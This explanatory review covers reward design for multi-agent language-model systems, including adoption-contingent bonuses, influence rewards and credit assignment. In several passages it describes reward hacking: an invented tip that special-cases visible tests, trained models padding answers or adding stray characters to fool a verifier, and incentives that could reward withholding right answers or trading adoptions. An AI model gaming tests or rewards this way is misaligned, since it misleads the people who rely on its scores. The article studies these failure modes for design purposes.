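# Rewarding AI agents when other agents adopt their contributions

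## What does it mean to reward an agent for what its peers adopt?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by writing text, running code, calling other software and reading the results. Developers often run several agents side by side, and those agents can use one another's work. For example, one agent might copy a fix that another posted for a common error, or drop its own answer in favour of one that another proposed. Whoever trains or pays the agents has to decide how to reward each of them, and one option is to make an agent's reward depend on whether the others adopt its contributions.

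A contribution is anything an agent offers its peers for use, such as an answer, a message, a piece of code or a written tip. The agent that made it is the contributor, a peer that uses it is an adopter, and the use itself is adoption.

### Reinforcement learning, alone and in a group

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A reward function assigns a number to the outcome, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

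For a language model, the action is usually a whole response. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives the usual objective as J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], the expected reward over prompts x and the responses y that a model with parameters θ produces, where R is between 0 and 1. One common method samples several responses to the same prompt, compares the reward of each with the average, and adjusts θ to make the higher-reward responses more probable. Because this calculation uses only the reward, training also favours any response that raises the reward without doing what the designer meant it to measure, which is called reward hacking.

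An incentive can also work without training. The experimenter describes a payoff in the prompt, and the model may consider it when choosing what to do. Such experiments measure how a model reacts to an incentive, but not what it would learn after being rewarded over thousands of rounds.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, lists seven differences between groups of language-model agents and older multi-agent learning, in which a fixed number of agents chose among simple actions. Language-model agents send each other free-form text, so a message can contain a plan, a criticism or a mistake. They often hold different roles, such as planner or critic. Their number can also change during a task. Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi K2.5 system to start up to 100 sub-agents. A reward could therefore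 attach at many levels, from the whole team down to a single message.

### Three kinds of reward

Agent i's own result is uᵢ, for instance 1 if it solves its task and 0 if it fails. The group's result is G, for instance the average of all the agents' u.

- Individual reward depends only on the agent's own result: rᵢ = uᵢ.
- Group-contingent reward depends on the result of the whole group: rᵢ = G.
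- Adoption-contingent reward reaches the contributor only if peers adopt its contribution: rᵢ = b × (number of adopters), where b is a fixed bonus.

A designer can also scale the adoption bonus by how much adoption changed the adopters' outcomes. This outcome-weighted adoption reward is the sum, over all adopters j, of uⱼ with the contribution minus uⱼ without it. The designer has to estimate the last term, because nobody observes how an adopter would have done without the contribution.

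Group-contingent and adoption-contingent reward are easy to confuse, because in both cases an agent gains from what happens to others. Reward transfer brings out the difference. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied games in which each player commits in advance to hand over a share of its future reward, and calculated how much players can keep for themselves while cooperation remains the best choice for each. Under such a contract, A profits whenever B does well, even if B never looked at anything A produced. An adoption bonus requires a link between a particular contribution and a particular peer. (Their work is game theory and involved no language models.)

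The literature has no settled category for rewarding an agent when its peers adopt its contributions. Zhang's survey sorts the rewards in use into eight families, including shared team reward, individual reward, rewards for playing a role well and rewards based on a judge's verdict in a debate. None of the eight is named for adoption. Of the 84 works the survey collects, only two attach a training signal to individual messages.

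An adoption bonus makes an agent's peers part of its reward function. When a test suite scores an agent's code, the score depends on the code and the tests, but an adoption score depends on other agents' judgement, so the same tip can earn a lot among credulous peers and nothing among careful ones. If the peers are learning too, the reward function shifts during training. The contributor can earn more by making better contributions, but also by doing anything else that raises the number of adoptions, such as posting first, wording a weak tip confidently or trading adoptions with peers.

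### Why designers want it

The argument for taking these risks is that individual reward gives an agent no reason to share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) isolates this problem in a game that ten agents play for 20 rounds. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and has two tasks open at a time. It can submit a task only once it has all the pieces the task requires. Agents lose nothing by asking for a piece or sending one. An agent earns a fixed sum for each task it submits, but nothing for sending a piece to a peer. However, the prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

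The researchers ran eight models from 2025 in this game without training them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks, sends and submits. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all rose above 90%, so they were able to ask for pieces and submit tasks. When software made every request and the models decided only whether to answer, all three stayed below 20% because they were not sending the pieces.

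A small bonus for sharing information raised the output of some models. When senders received $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece they truthfully shared, o3's output rose by 191%, from about 34 tasks to about 100. GPT-5-mini's rose by 75%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4, which had shared readily without the bonus, fell by 5%. This is good evidence that a modest incentive can get models that withhold information to share it. It is only indirect evidence about adoption, because senders received the bonus whether or not the recipient used the piece.

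Group-contingent reward also gives agents a reason to share, but a weak one, because the team's final result reflects everything every agent did and so carries little information about any single message. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of reward with a more detailed one. Each agent saw part of a table of ratings, and together they had to find the best option. One version of the training rewarded only the team's final outcome. The other rewarded each shared rating by how much it raised the probability of the right option, calculated from the information each listener already had. On seven collaboration tasks outside the training, Qwen3-8B's total score rose from 353 out of 700 to 364 with the outcome reward and to 384 with the detailed rewards. Two smaller models showed the same ordering.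 The detailed version also rewarded agents for using what they received, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding sharing.

That reward did not depend on adoption either, since a contributor received it even if the listener ignored the message. It also required a toy problem in which a program can compute the value of every fact. Outside such problems, nobody can calculate what a message should be worth to its reader. Adoption is attractive largely as a substitute for that value, because a log of who used what is often available.

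### What counts as adoption

How good a substitute adoption is depends on how it is measured. The most general measure is how much a message changes the peer's action. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) studies small game-playing agents that send each other signals from a short fixed list. It measures the sender's influence by how far the receiver's policy given the actual signal differs from its policy averaged over the other signals the sender could have sent. One version of the measure is log[p(action | observation, message) / p(action | observation)]. With logarithms to base 2, a message that doubles the probability of the action the peer then takes scores 1, and a message that makes no difference scores 0, so the sender gets no credit if the peer would have acted the same way anyway. But harmful influence scores as highly as helpful influence, which is one reason *PIMAEX*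 also includes a term that multiplies influence by the peer's own reward. The measure is also harder to apply to free-form text, because there is no short list of alternative messages to average over.

A changed answer is easier to record, because the peer can be asked the same question before and after it reads the contribution. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a language model trained mainly on a reward for persuading others, which is close to rewarding adoption, with a changed opinion as the measure. Changed answers are sometimes better and sometimes worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents in a debate also switch from correct answers to incorrect ones, and that promising them a reward for correctness in the prompt did not significantly reduce this. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. When they initially disagreed, the debate corrected a wrong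 answer far more often than it replaced a correct one. Neither study rewarded agents for persuading their peers, but together they suggest that rewarding each changed answer would produce mostly corrections in some settings and many errors in others.

Counting changes also leaves out contributions that help a peer keep a correct answer. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) has this problem with a reward equal to the change in the peer's score, because that change is zero when a right answer stays right. The paper addresses this by averaging the change with the final score. If scores range from 0 to 1, the reward is 1 when the peer goes from wrong to right, 0.5 when it stays right, and −0.5 when it goes from right to wrong.

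Reuse is the natural measure for code and written instructions. EvoMap, a platform where agents publish instruction sets for one another, records a call when an agent downloads an item and a reuse when the agent successfully applies it. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of the called items of the most concrete type were also counted as reused, so in practice the two numbers nearly coincide. It also found that most of the called items in a topic were among the oldest. Older items have had longer to collect calls, so a reuse count partly measures age. The count also misses cases where an agent reads a solution and rewrites the idea in its own code.

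Citation, where a peer names or acknowledges the contribution, is the easiest measure to collect and probably the weakest. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) rewarded debating agents for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" after they stopped engaging with one another during training and gave only final answers. That reward went to the agent that wrote the phrase, not to the contributor, but rewarding contributors for citations has the same weakness, because an agent can write "I agree" without having used a contribution, or use a great deal of it without mentioning it.

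In many systems the adopter is a coordinator that picks one proposal from several. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) uses a two-agent example to show that rewarding only the selected agent can reward one that adds nothing. Suppose both agents' answers are correct and the coordinator picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time. Agent 1 earns 0.8 on average, even though the system would still answer correctly every time without it. A milder form of this problem appears in *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), where part of an agent's reward is the similarity between its output and the coordinator's final output. An agent that reached the same conclusion independently scores as well on that part as one whose text the coordinator copied.

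Being read is a weaker condition than any of these, and in one experiment agents consulted better-informed peers more often with no detectable benefit to their answers. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave six agents one passage each, and only two of the passages held evidence for the question. A selection program learned from experience whose answers each agent should read. No contributor received a reward. With the model Qwen3-32B, letting the program keep its memory from earlier questions raised the share of readings that went to another agent with evidence by 4.9 percentage points. The quality of final answers, measured on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the reference answer, changed by −1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +0.6.

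### An honest tip and a cheating tip

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Four agents, A, B, C and D, write programs. Each can run some visible tests on its code, but the goal is true success, meaning that the program works in general. Without help, every agent has a true success rate of 0.5 and passes the visible tests at the same rate.

Agent A can post one of two tips. The honest tip explains a better method, which raises an adopter's true success and its pass rate to 0.7. Two of the three peers adopt it. The cheating tip explains how to recognise the visible tests and return the expected outputs. It raises an adopter's pass rate to 0.95 but lowers its true success to 0.3, because the adopter works on the tests instead of the problem. All three peers adopt it because they can check only the pass rate. A uses neither tip itself.

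With a bonus of 0.1 per adopter, A earns 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the honest tip and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for the cheating one. The mean true success of the four agents is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.6 after the honest tip and (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.35 after the cheating one. Summed over adopters, true success rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 with the honest tip and falls by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 with the cheating one, while the pass rate rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 with the honest tip and by 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 with the cheating one.

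| What A's reward measures | No tip | Honest tip | Cheating tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own true success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per adopter | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean true success of the four agents | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Summed change in adopters' true success | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Summed change in adopters' pass rate | 0 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

Individual reward leaves A indifferent between helping, cheating and staying silent, so adding even a tiny adoption bonus makes A favour the cheating tip. If A instead earns the group's mean true success plus the bonus, the totals are 0.8 for the honest tip and 0.65 for the cheating one, and the cheating tip earns more only when the bonus exceeds 0.25 per adopter. The same bonus can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on the reward it is added to.

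The group's mean ranks the tips correctly, but A would learn from it slowly. If each agent attempts one task and they succeed or fail independently, chance moves the mean of four results by about 0.25 in a typical round, while the honest tip moves it by 0.1. A needs many rounds to detect the tip's effect, but the number of adopters is visible immediately.

Weighting adoption by outcomes corrects the ranking only if the designer measures the right outcome. A loses 0.6 for the cheating tip when the measure is true success, but when the measure is the visible tests, the cheating tip earns more than three times as much as the honest one, a wider margin than under the plain bonus. In practice, the visible tests are often all a designer has. Rewarding true success requires a verifier (a program or model that scores whether work is correct) with tests that the agents cannot see.

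## How is adoption turned into a training reward?

Training requires a numerical reward for everything the contributor does. To reward adoption, that number must reflect whether a contribution changed what a peer did. An outcome-weighted reward must also reflect whether the change helped. Few published reward functions meet both requirements. The oldest ones come from experiments with small game-playing agents, where a program can calculate how a peer would have acted in other circumstances. That calculation is much harder with language models, and researchers have mostly used cruder substitutes.

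### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for influencing one another. Agent i's reward at each step is αeᵢ + βcᵢ, where eᵢ is what it earns in the game, cᵢ is its influence on its peers, and α and β are weights. Influence is a sum over the peers j:

cᵢ = Σⱼ D_KL[p(aⱼ | aᵢ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

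Here sⱼ is what peer j observes, and p(aⱼ | aᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that j takes action aⱼ when i has taken action aᵢ. The second probability, p(aⱼ | sⱼ), is the average of the first over all the actions i might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(aⱼ | aᵢ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)] over the actions j might take next. It is 0 if i's action did not change j's policy, and it grows with the size of the change.

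Suppose i is equally likely to turn left or right. If i turns left, j also turns left 90% of the time, and if i turns right, j turns left 10% of the time, so j turns left half the time on average. When i turns left, its influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53.

Because of the averaging, an agent gets little reward for an action it almost always takes. If i turns left 99% of the time, j's average policy is almost identical to its policy after a left turn, so i's influence from turning left drops to about 0.0005. Similarly, an agent that reliably posts the right fix would get almost no reward even if every peer used the fix every time, whereas a simple count of adoptions would reward the agent in full.

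Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where five agents earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy agents ruin the supply. They measured influence in three ways. In the first experiment, the training program computed influence directly from the peers' policies. In the second, agents sent each other symbols, and senders earned the bonus for their symbols' effect on a peer's next action. In the third, each agent learned to predict its peers' actions and used those predictions to estimate its own influence.

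| Training | Collective reward, Cleanup | Collective reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by the agent itself | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat individual reward, but the best version differed between games. The figures come from the best of many training settings, with five runs each. For Harvest, the researchers also discarded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor inflated the total.

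A recording from Cleanup suggests how influence helped. One agent received the bonus and learned to move only when heading for an apple. Peers could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view, so they had a reason to react to it.

However, the formula does not require the influence to be helpful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the reward as encouraging agents to affect others' actions whether or not anyone benefits, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence one another in uncooperative ways. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or eat apples. Agents with the influence bonus opened the box in 88% of runs, and agents without it never did. But opening the box both influenced the other agent and helped it, so the test could not have revealed harmful influence.

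Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are safer than actions because a listener can ignore them. In their experiment, the listener chose its actions using a policy trained only on its own game reward, so it should learn to react only to messages that help it. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence from messages also earned more across 100 training configurations, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded the message-writing part of the network only for influence.

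This protection depends on the listener's training and on repeated contact, since a sender that misleads a peer loses influence over it later. Jaques and colleagues note that one-off encounters may not offer the same protection. Language models also often lack the necessary training. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, for example, found that debating models gave up correct answers after reading their peers' responses, and a reward for influence would credit the sender for each of those changes.

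### Weighing influence by its value

One remedy is to multiply influence by what it is worth to the peer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, compared rewards with and without this weighting. They measured influence on what happens to a peer, not on what it chooses. An agent standing on a switch, for instance, opens a door for another agent that was trying to get through anyway. (*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly adds a bonus for influence on a peer's next state to the team's reward.)

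In both versions, agent 1 receives the team's reward, a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a bonus for influencing agent 2. The unweighted influence bonus is log(p/q), where p is the probability that agent 2 reaches its next state s₂′ given what both agents are doing, and q is the same probability averaged over what agent 1 might be doing. The weighted bonus is

u₂ + γ(1 − q/p)V₂(s′)

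where u₂ is agent 2's own curiosity bonus, V₂(s′) is the reward agent 2 can expect from the new situation onwards, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for slightly less.

If agent 1's help raises the probability that agent 2 gets through a door from 0.2 to 0.8, the unweighted bonus is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2, regardless of what is behind the door. With γ = 1, the second term of the weighted bonus is (1 − 0.2/0.8) × 100 = 75 if the room behind the door is worth 100 to agent 2, and 0 if the room is worthless.

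Wang and colleagues tested this difference in a maze with four rooms, only one of which offered a reward. Two of the six combinations of a switch and a door led to that room. After 7,400 training updates, the unweighted bonus was still similar for all three doors, while the weighted bonus distinguished the two useful combinations, and agents trained with it did better. In a simpler maze, where every door led somewhere useful, training converged faster with the unweighted bonus, because the weighted one requires first learning the value of each situation.

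The same study tried a more obvious method, adding the peers' curiosity bonuses and expected future reward to the agent's own. This gives the agent credit for everything good that happens to its peers, whether or not it contributed. The resulting signal was noisy, and agents did not learn to get through the simpler maze, though they did with either influence bonus. Jaques's reward, with curiosity added, also failed there. Both the peers' reward and the comparison with what would have happened without the agent therefore seem to matter, at least in mazes with very rare rewards.

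Kölle and colleagues put both kinds of influence into one formula. For sending messages to its peers, agent i earns

rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · PIᵢⱼ + β · PIᵢⱼ · rⱼ + γ · VIᵢⱼ]

PIᵢⱼ is the effect of i's message on j's policy, rⱼ is the reward j then receives, and VIᵢⱼ is how much the message changes j's expected future reward. The weights α, β and γ switch the three terms on and off. The comparison weights all alternative messages equally, so an agent that always sends the same useful message can keep earning reward, which it can't under Jaques's formula.

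The β term uses the peer's reward, not the improvement in it, so it can reward bad advice even though it looks like an outcome-weighted adoption reward. Suppose a peer can pick a task worth 10 or one worth 5. A message doubles the probability that it picks the one worth 5, and the peer does so. With logarithms to base 2, PI is 1 and the sender earns 5 through the β term. The γ term would penalise the same message, because the peer's expected reward has fallen.

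Kölle and colleagues tested each of the three influence terms separately in a game with four agents. An agent earns 1 when it consumes an item from its own production line. It can also explore, which earns nothing immediately, but 2,000 successful explorations raise production for everyone. Exploration is guaranteed to succeed only when at least two agents explore at once. Agents with no bonus got worse during training. A curiosity bonus helped, and adding any one of the influence terms helped further.

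The β term produced the highest total reward and the steadiest results. Two of the agents trained with it did most of the exploring, and the other two mostly consumed. The α term, which rewards influence regardless of its effect, produced the most exploration. It is the crudest measure of influence, but it still did better than no influence reward. The γ term seems best justified but did not perform best. The ranking of the three terms could easily change, though, because each version had three training runs and the tests used only one game.

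### Crediting an agent with its peers' later answers

Averaging over alternative messages is impractical with free-form text, and *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving out the comparison. It trains small language models to solve problems in groups. Each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and answers again, and a majority vote decides the group's final answer. A verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it is correct.

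Their main formula is the influence-aware verification reward. For the answer that agent i gives in turn t of a debate with T turns and A agents, it is

Rᵢₜ = [vᵢₜ + Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · (1/A) Σⱼ vⱼₖ] / (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ)

where vᵢₜ is the verifier's score for the answer, k runs over the turns after t, and vⱼₖ is the score of agent j's answer in turn k. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later turns. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the algorithm aims to maximise its expected value.

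No term in this reward depends on whether a peer used the answer. Suppose that in a debate with three agents, two turns and γ = 1, agent A's first answer scores 0.2 and all three agents score 0.9 in the second turn. A earns (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 for its first answer, whether its peers found the key idea in it or ignored it. This is a group-contingent reward spread over the later turns, and it resembles the version that gave Wang and colleagues a noisy signal. Training could still detect real influence, because over many debates a useful answer will precede better scores more often than a useless one. But the algorithm has to separate that effect from luck and from everything the other agents did.

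Park and colleagues also describe two simpler formulas. One uses only the score of the agent's current answer. The other, a cumulative reward, adds the agent's own later scores but not its peers'. The paper's training details refer to the cumulative reward, and none of its five experiments compares the formulas. The results are therefore evidence about training language models in a debate, but not about whether rewarding them for their peers' scores made a difference.

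That training improved the debates. The researchers trained Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to judge whether one statement follows from another, then had three copies debate school mathematics problems. The copies' accuracy rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while that of untrained copies fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. In a separate check, models trained and tested on mathematics scored about the same working alone as the original model (60.4% and 61.1%, against 60.9%), so the gain came from how they used the debate.

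However, the prompt showed the agents the verifier's score for every answer as well as the answers themselves, and it described the scores as generally reliable. The verifier judged more than 90% of answers correctly, so an agent could do well by adopting whichever answer had the highest score. Real groups of agents would rarely have such reliable scores.

The trained models also learned to raise their scores without reasoning better. Some gave very short answers, and when the researchers penalised those, some padded their answers with meaningless text. Others repeated words or added stray characters after the final answer. The researchers had to add a separate penalty or check for each trick. A reward that includes peers' scores has the same weaknesses, because a contributor can also gain when its peers exploit the verifier.

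### Bonuses for changing the majority's answer

Park and colleagues also tested explicit incentives for influence, because helping the group can initially lower an agent's own reward. They illustrate this with a two-turn game in which an agent can either give its best conventional answer for a reward of R_ind or contribute an unfinished idea for a smaller reward, R_col. If both agents contribute ideas in the first turn, they solve the problem and each receives a reward of 1 in the second. An agent whose partner contributes with probability π should also contribute if (1 − R_ind)π ≥ R_ind − R_col. With R_ind = 0.6 and R_col = 0.4, an agent should contribute only if its partner does so at least half the time.

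An unfinished or even wrong answer can be valuable. In one logged debate, three agents had to work out how many limbs a person would grow in 15 days if they grew a new arm every three days and a new leg every five. Two agents correctly found five arms and three legs but gave the wrong total, and the third was also wrong. In the next turn, all three gave the correct answer, eight.

The researchers therefore set separate rewards for influencing others with right answers and with wrong ones. If the majority moves from a wrong answer to the right one, an agent whose previous answer was right earns β₁, and one whose previous answer was wrong earns β₀. If the majority moves from right to wrong, the agent loses the same amount. Again, this applies whether or not the agent caused the change.

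The paper swaps the labels of its measures for right and wrong answers. Each measure is the share of cases in which the majority moved from wrong to right, minus the share in which it moved from right to wrong. Calculating both measures from the shares in the paper shows that the 17.2% improvement it reports with β₀ set to 2 is in the measure for right answers, and the 1.32% decline it reports with β₁ set to 2 is in the measure for wrong answers. The swapped labels would suggest, mistakenly, that it helps to reward useful mistakes but not to reward persuading others of the truth.

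| Incentive | Net corrections when the agent was right | Net corrections when the agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0151 | −0.0227 |
| β₁ = 2, for influence through right answers | 0.0161 | −0.0230 |
| β₀ = 2, for influence through wrong answers | 0.0177 | −0.0199 |

(The figure of 0.0161 assumes that one share, printed as 0.0686, should be 0.0069, which is the only value consistent with the rest of the row.)

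Each incentive slightly improved the measure it was meant to improve, and β₀ improved both. The gains on the intended measures were 0.10 and 0.28 percentage points, or between one and four questions on the paper's test sets of 1,200 and 1,319 questions. The paper gives no margin of error for these gains, so the experiment does not show that either incentive works, or that one works better than the other.

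The β₀ incentive could also, in principle, reward agents for withholding the right answer. With β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0, an agent gains a bonus of 2 if it was wrong just before the majority corrected itself, and no bonus if it was right. That bonus is twice the highest score the verifier can give, so an agent that expected a correction could get a higher total reward this way. Park and colleagues do not report that this happened.

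### Similarity to the coordinator's output

A group with a coordinator offers what looks like a more direct measure of adoption, because the designer can compare each agent's text with the final output. *From Debate to Equilibrium* does this in a system where a coordinator sends a short strategy to several models, collects their answers and writes a final one. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: the similarity of its answer to the final output, its score on the task, and a rating of what it added to the group's solution. Similarity is the cosine

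sim(u, C) = (u · C) / (‖u‖ ‖C‖)

where u and C are lists of numbers that represent the agent's answer and the coordinator's output. It equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction.

A high score can reflect mere agreement, and agreement is most of what an agent in this system can learn. The agents do not see one another's answers, and training does not change the language models themselves. It only adjusts a small network for each agent, which sets how random the model's word choice is and how strongly to discourage repetition. The network can learn to make answers more predictable, which will tend to bring them closer to the consensus, but it cannot learn to make a better argument.

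This makes the similarity reward closer to a reward for guessing the consensus than to one for being adopted. If two agents make the same mistake and the coordinator accepts it, a third agent with the right answer will probably get the lowest similarity score. Only the other parts of the reward can offset that low score.

The consensus is still a useful target when it is usually right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the system reached 62.7% with random rewards, 74.3% with the similarity reward alone and 81.5% with all three parts. These results don't measure how often the coordinator adopted an agent's answer. To find out, the designer could run the coordinator again without one agent's answer and see how much the output changes. This is the idea behind marginal contribution.

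### Rewarding the adopter

All of these rewards go to the agent whose work might influence others. A designer can instead reward the agent that decides whether to use that work. Park and colleagues also tried this, with incentives for agents to revise their own answers. One incentive rewards an agent for changing a wrong answer to the right one when the majority is already right, and penalises the opposite change. It raised net corrections in these cases by 9.5%, from 0.1757 to 0.1924.

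The improvement came mainly from agents abandoning correct answers less often, not from more adoption. The share of cases in which an agent abandoned a correct answer that the majority shared fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. The share in which an agent switched to the correct answer also fell, from 22.9% to 21.9%.

A second incentive rewarded agents for correcting themselves when the majority was wrong. The paper reports a 2.57% gain, from a baseline of 0.0661 to 0.0678. But the shares used to calculate that baseline give 0.0681, which would make the result a slight decrease.

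*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* rewards the adopter for choosing the right peer to read, and the peer that wrote the helpful answer receives nothing. The reward averages the change in the adopter's score with the adopter's final score. It trains a separate selection program and leaves the language models unchanged. The program predicts how useful each peer will be from features such as how much the peer's answer differs from the adopter's and how well reading that peer has worked before. It then adds a bonus for peers whose usefulness is uncertain and picks the peer with the highest total.

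In the main test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage, and only two passages contained evidence for the question. The experimenters assigned the passages at random for every question, so no peer was always worth reading. After five rounds of reading and revising, 31.3% of answers exactly matched the reference answer, up from 15.0% at the start. When the models themselves chose whom to read, with the same information and a prompt to try different peers, only 22.5% of answers matched.

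Without intervention, models tended to choose one peer early and stick with it. In another test, GPT-5 read the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. A bonus for being read would have gone almost entirely to Qwen2.5-7B, regardless of how good its answers were.

Rewarding the adopter has its own drawbacks. The selection program needs correct answers to learn from, although it also beat the other methods on a second set of questions without further training. Rewarding the adopter also gives contributors no reason to share anything, which is the problem adoption rewards are supposed to solve.

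Rewarding contributors and rewarding adopters could complement each other. Jaques's argument for rewarding influential messages assumes a listener that has learned to ignore useless ones, and rewarding the adopter is a way to train such a listener. A contributor could then earn a bonus only by convincing peers whose own reward depends on the quality of the advice. Among language models, the closest test is a set of three-turn debates in which Park and colleagues used all their incentives at once, for revising one's own answer and for influencing others. Accuracy improved, but they describe the gain as "relatively modest".

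## How much of a result does each agent deserve credit for?

Several of the rewards above go to an agent when its peers do well, whether or not it helped them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's behaviour contributed to a shared result. Credit used in training only has to push each agent's policy in the right direction. If designers use it to set payments, the amounts should also add up to what the group gained.

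### One reward for the whole group

The simplest approach rewards every agent with the group's full result, G. On average, this trains each agent correctly. After each attempt, the training algorithm multiplies G by Ψᵢ, the change in agent i's parameters that would make its latest output more probable. Sometimes a peer's luck raises G when agent i has written something useless, and the algorithm reinforces the useless output. But that luck is just as likely to accompany agent i's good outputs, so its effects cancel over many attempts. The average of ΨᵢG is therefore the system gradient for agent i, the direction in which changing its parameters raises the group's expected result fastest.

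The noise takes many attempts to cancel out, however. If an honest tip raises the group's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the group would need about 200 attempts with the tip and 200 without it for the expected difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error. In a larger group, each agent usually has a smaller effect on the result, so detecting that effect takes even more attempts. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes slow learning in such groups to this noise.

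Shared reward can still train a pair of language models. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAGRPO, which compares the reward for each joint attempt at a task with the average reward over several attempts. Every agent learns from the same resulting number.

In one coding test, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without communicating. The reward covered structure, syntax and the share of tests passed, plus a bonus when the main function properly used the helper. The bonus depended on adoption, but both agents received it, so it was part of a group-contingent reward.

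Training raised the pair's score for using the helper from 24.0% to 83.7%, and the share of tests passed from 40.1% to 71.2%, on programming problems that the researchers selected or wrote because they can be divided. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems passed 66.7%. On HumanEval, a standard set that includes problems too simple to divide, the trained pair passed 61.6%, against 64.8% for the single model without training. Liu and colleagues report that these simple problems push training towards empty cooperation, where the main function merely wraps the helper. An adoption bonus rewards this wrapping because the main function still uses the helper.

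They did not train a pair with individual rewards or divided credit, so their results show that shared reward works for two agents on short tasks, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

### Comparing the result with and without an agent

A difference reward isolates an agent's effect by asking what would have happened if it had done something else. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) gives the formula, from earlier work on multi-agent learning, as

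Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where z is what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, and cᵢ is a fixed alternative action for agent i. If the alternative is to contribute nothing, the difference reward is agent i's marginal contribution, meaning the group's result with its contribution minus the result without it.

For example, suppose agent A can post a script for a task and agent B can post a patch for A's script. The patch is useless on its own.

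| Contributions available | Group's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A's script only | 0.6 |
| B's patch only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

When both are available, A's marginal contribution is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and B's is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

In practice, somebody has to find out what the group would have achieved without each agent. Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, calculate this directly when they know the reward function, and otherwise train a network to predict the reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced an influential alternative, COMA, which trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward from everyone's actions. COMA compares an agent's action with the average of all the actions it might have taken, while holding its peers' actions fixed. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*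 (2020) writes out the calculation, which in slightly simpler notation is

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σᵤ′ π(u′ | oᵢ) Q(s, (u′, u₋ᵢ))

Here Q is the critic's prediction, s is the situation, u is the actions of all agents, and u₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i. The sum runs over agent i's possible actions u′, each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy π, given the agent's observation oᵢ.

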